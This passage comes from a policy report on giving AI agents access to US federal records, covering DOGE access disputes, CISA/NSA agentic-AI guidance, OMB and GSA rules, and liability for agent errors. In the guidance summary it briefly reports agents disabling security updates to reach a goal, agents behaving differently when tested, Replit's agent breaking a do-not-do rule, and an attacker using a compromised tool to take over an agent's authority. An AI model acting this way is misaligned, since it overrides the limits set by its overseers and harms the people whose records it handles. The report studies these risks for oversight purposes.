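| Treasury | One person had edit access, which officials called a mistake | Whether the access was lawful, on which the preliminary rulings of 2025 differed |
| Social Security | Staff used an unapproved outside server, by the government's own account | Whether staff defied the court, and exactly what data they shared |
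| Labor, HHS and the consumer bureau | One affiliate had administrator access at HHS | Whether DOGE's affiliates were the agencies' employees |

### Schneier's testimony

Security expert Bruce Schneier made some of the broadest accusations in his *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2025). He said DOGE staff had removed access controls and audit logs, copied data to less secure places, pooled records from many agencies and fed them to AI tools. He compared pooling the data to replacing a building's separate office keys with one key that opens every door, so a thief needs to steal only one key to reach everything.

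The later record supports some of Schneier's claims. OPM did skip safeguards, and the Social Security correction fits his warning that nobody could establish what DOGE had copied. His claim that staff took data partly to train AI systems remains an allegation. He also cites a still unproven report from a whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board that someone with a Russian internet address tried to log in with correct DOGE passwords almost as soon as the accounts existed. The system blocked those attempts. Schneier gave a sworn declaration in the OPM case, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

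Schneier's point about errors may be his most useful one for agents. DOGE affiliates claimed that people over 150 were receiving Social Security. Schneier attributes the claim to the way an old programming language handled dates, and argues that such errors multiply when agencies join their databases. An agent might not know about the quirk either, and one with write access could stop a payment because of it. His statement that no responsible company was giving customer interactions to agents at scale is now out of date.

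### The guidance from CISA, NSA and their partners

Cybersecurity agencies have since written advice specifically about agents. NSA (2026) announced it on April 30 and CISA (2026) on May 1, together with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), sorts the risks into five groups:

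- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than it needs. In the example, a procurement agent can reach finance systems, email and contracts, and an attacker who takes over one minor tool uses the agent's authority to approve payments.
- **Design and configuration.** The system checks permissions once at startup and keeps relying on that decision, or a poorly separated network lets an intruder move from one agent to the next.
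- **Behaviour.** The agent meets its goal in a harmful way, such as turning off security updates to avoid restarts. It may also act differently when it appears to be under test.
- **Structure.** One agent's error spreads through others that trust its output.
- **Accountability.** Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the scattered logs don't reveal which of them caused it.

Many of the agencies' recommendations match designs that engineers have proposed. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a register, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't listed. Its credentials should be short-lived, and a central service should check every request as it happens. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or write to logs. People should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers, not the agent, should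 decide which actions those are. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed, since eliminating it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

The most consequential advice, in the introduction, is that organizations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access and should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Two of GSA's three hackathon demonstrations, the Medicare lookup and the veteran's disability claim, would fail that standard if someone connected them to live records. So one part of the government was encouraging staff to prototype uses that another part had advised against deploying. That is defensible while the prototypes stay in sandboxes, but less so once they move to production.

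Some of the other advice is weaker. The agencies want models to consider how far to trust each source, which models can't do reliably. They also recommend written "do-not-do" rules and a second agent to check the first. Both may help as extra safeguards, but Replit's agent broke such a rule, and Nadella warns against having one opaque model watch another. The guidance gives little indication of which of its many measures an agency with a small budget should adopt first. It is also only advisory, with a disclaimer that its contents are general and should not be relied on as legal advice.

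### Rules that bind agencies and vendors

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, binds agencies. It defines AI as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people, and it presumes that decisions about important federal benefits qualify. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who run it and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected should have access to timely human review and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt.

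This helps more with agents that decide claims than with agents that only handle them. An agency could argue that an agent that copies a claimant's answers into a form isn't the basis for any decision. But if the agent enters the wrong date of injury, that error alone may make the caseworker's decision wrong. The memorandum also sets no limits on which records an agent may open or change.

GSA released its AI contract clause, the newest of the rules, at the end of September 2026, and it took effect on October 19 with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The clause covers contracts in which the government buys a language model product, and it names agentic systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A contractor must report a material violation within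 72 hours and pass the main duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may suspend use of a model at any time. The contractor has seven days to disclose a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails, which matters to an agency whose agent passed its tests on an earlier version. The clause also protects records that reveal how the government uses a model, which could include an agent's query history.

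In June, GSA asked for comments on a draft that it described as covering the basic safeguarding of data. The final duties keep that focus, dealing with what vendors may do with government data more than what an agency's agent may do to a record. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a "significant improvement", as reported in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, still objected that the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that officials could interpret in very different ways.

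Cloud vendors must also pass FedRAMP, a government-wide security review that GSA runs and Congress wrote into law in 2022. Agencies are generally supposed to use only cloud services that have been through it. Assessors check the vendor's service against controls from the NIST catalog, including least privilege, encryption and logging. But FedRAMP authorization covers the vendor's product, while the agency decides which databases to connect and what credential to provide, so authorization doesn't limit what a chatbot can do with an administrator login.

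| Rule | Binding on | Agents' permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | Agencies | Not mentioned, but access depends on an employee's need |
| FISMA and the NIST catalog | Agencies, and contractors that run systems for them | Least privilege covers programs that act for users |
| CISA and NSA guidance | Nobody | Covered in detail |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies | No specific limits |
| GSA clause | Vendors whose contracts include it | Names agentic systems, but deals mainly with data |
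| FedRAMP | Agencies, and vendors that want to sell them cloud services | Covers the vendor's service, not the access an agency grants |

The only document that covers agents' permissions in detail is voluntary. An agency could make parts of it binding without a new law by writing them into its authorizations to operate or its contracts.

### Who answers for a wrong claim

Suppose a veteran uses an agent to file a disability claim on a government website, and the agent enters the wrong year of injury. The veteran submitted the claim, so the VA will treat the statement as the veteran's. Federal law punishes false statements only if the person makes them knowingly, so an honest veteran shouldn't face a penalty. But the VA can still demand repayment of money it paid in error. The veteran could ask the VA to waive the debt, and a record of what the agent asked and what the veteran answered would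 strengthen the request.

Now suppose that the VA's own agent overwrites the veteran's bank details while processing the claim. The agency is responsible for the record whether a person or an agent changed it. The veteran can ask for a correction under the Privacy Act. The agency must acknowledge the request within 10 working days, then promptly correct the record or explain its refusal. If it refuses, the veteran can request a review, which should normally take no more than 30 working days. The veteran can also add a statement of disagreement to the file and go to court.

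Correcting a record doesn't reverse a decision that the agency based on the old one. The veteran must appeal the decision separately, usually within a year, and may miss the deadline if an agent also changed the address the letter was sent to. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and agencies can exempt some law-enforcement files.

Damages are harder to get than a corrected record. The Privacy Act allows them only if the agency acted intentionally or willfully, and few agent errors would meet that test unless officials knew that the agent was corrupting records and left it running. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2012 that these damages cover financial losses, not distress. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over its employees' negligence, but it excludes many policy choices and the negligence of independent contractors. A claimant would have to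 trace the agent's mistake to an employee's careless act, such as connecting the agent without testing it.

The vendor answers mainly to the agency, under a contract that the veteran isn't a party to. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors commenting on GSA's June draft disagreed about who should bear that responsibility. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. Nvidia objected to placing duties on a model's publisher, who may never receive any government data. Both arguments have some merit, but if the agency accepted both, neither company would answer for the bank details. The final clause makes the prime contractor responsible for implementing it. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning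 costs at 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract for cause. The cap applies to the agency's costs, so it doesn't help the veteran.

These remedies apply to one person at a time. An agent that misreads a date format may damage every file it handles that week, whereas a clerk who misreads a form damages only one. The Privacy Act doesn't require an agency that corrects one record to look for others with the same error. The agency could look for them quite easily, but only if its log showed which agent made each change and kept the old values.

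### The case for speed and the case for delay

Slow systems harm people too. A veteran who waits months for a decision may go into debt, and staff who retype forms also make mistakes. Old systems can also be breached without any agent involved. The OPM breach, which EFF dates to 2015, exposed the personal information of 22.1 million people. Agencies also learn from using agents, and a ban on every live trial would leave them with only the kind of invented tasks that researchers already have. Even the cautious guidance from CISA and NSA recommends deploying agents gradually, starting with low-risk work.

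The strongest argument for delay is that courts rule slowly. The OPM plaintiffs waited 20 months for a final ruling on whether the access was lawful. By then most of the DOGE staff had left, and the court still had to decide what to do about any copies of the records. An agent could read or change the same records in an afternoon. Most of the people whose records it handles can't switch to another provider, as an online shop's customers can, and many need their next payment to cover the rent.

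The two arguments apply to different kinds of work. An agency can let agents search open data now, or draft a form that the claimant or a caseworker checks and submits, with little added risk. It should not let an agent change live benefits records on its own until it has shown, on a copy of the system, that it can list every change the agent made, restore the old values and notify the people affected. It can prepare for that test while the safer uses are running.
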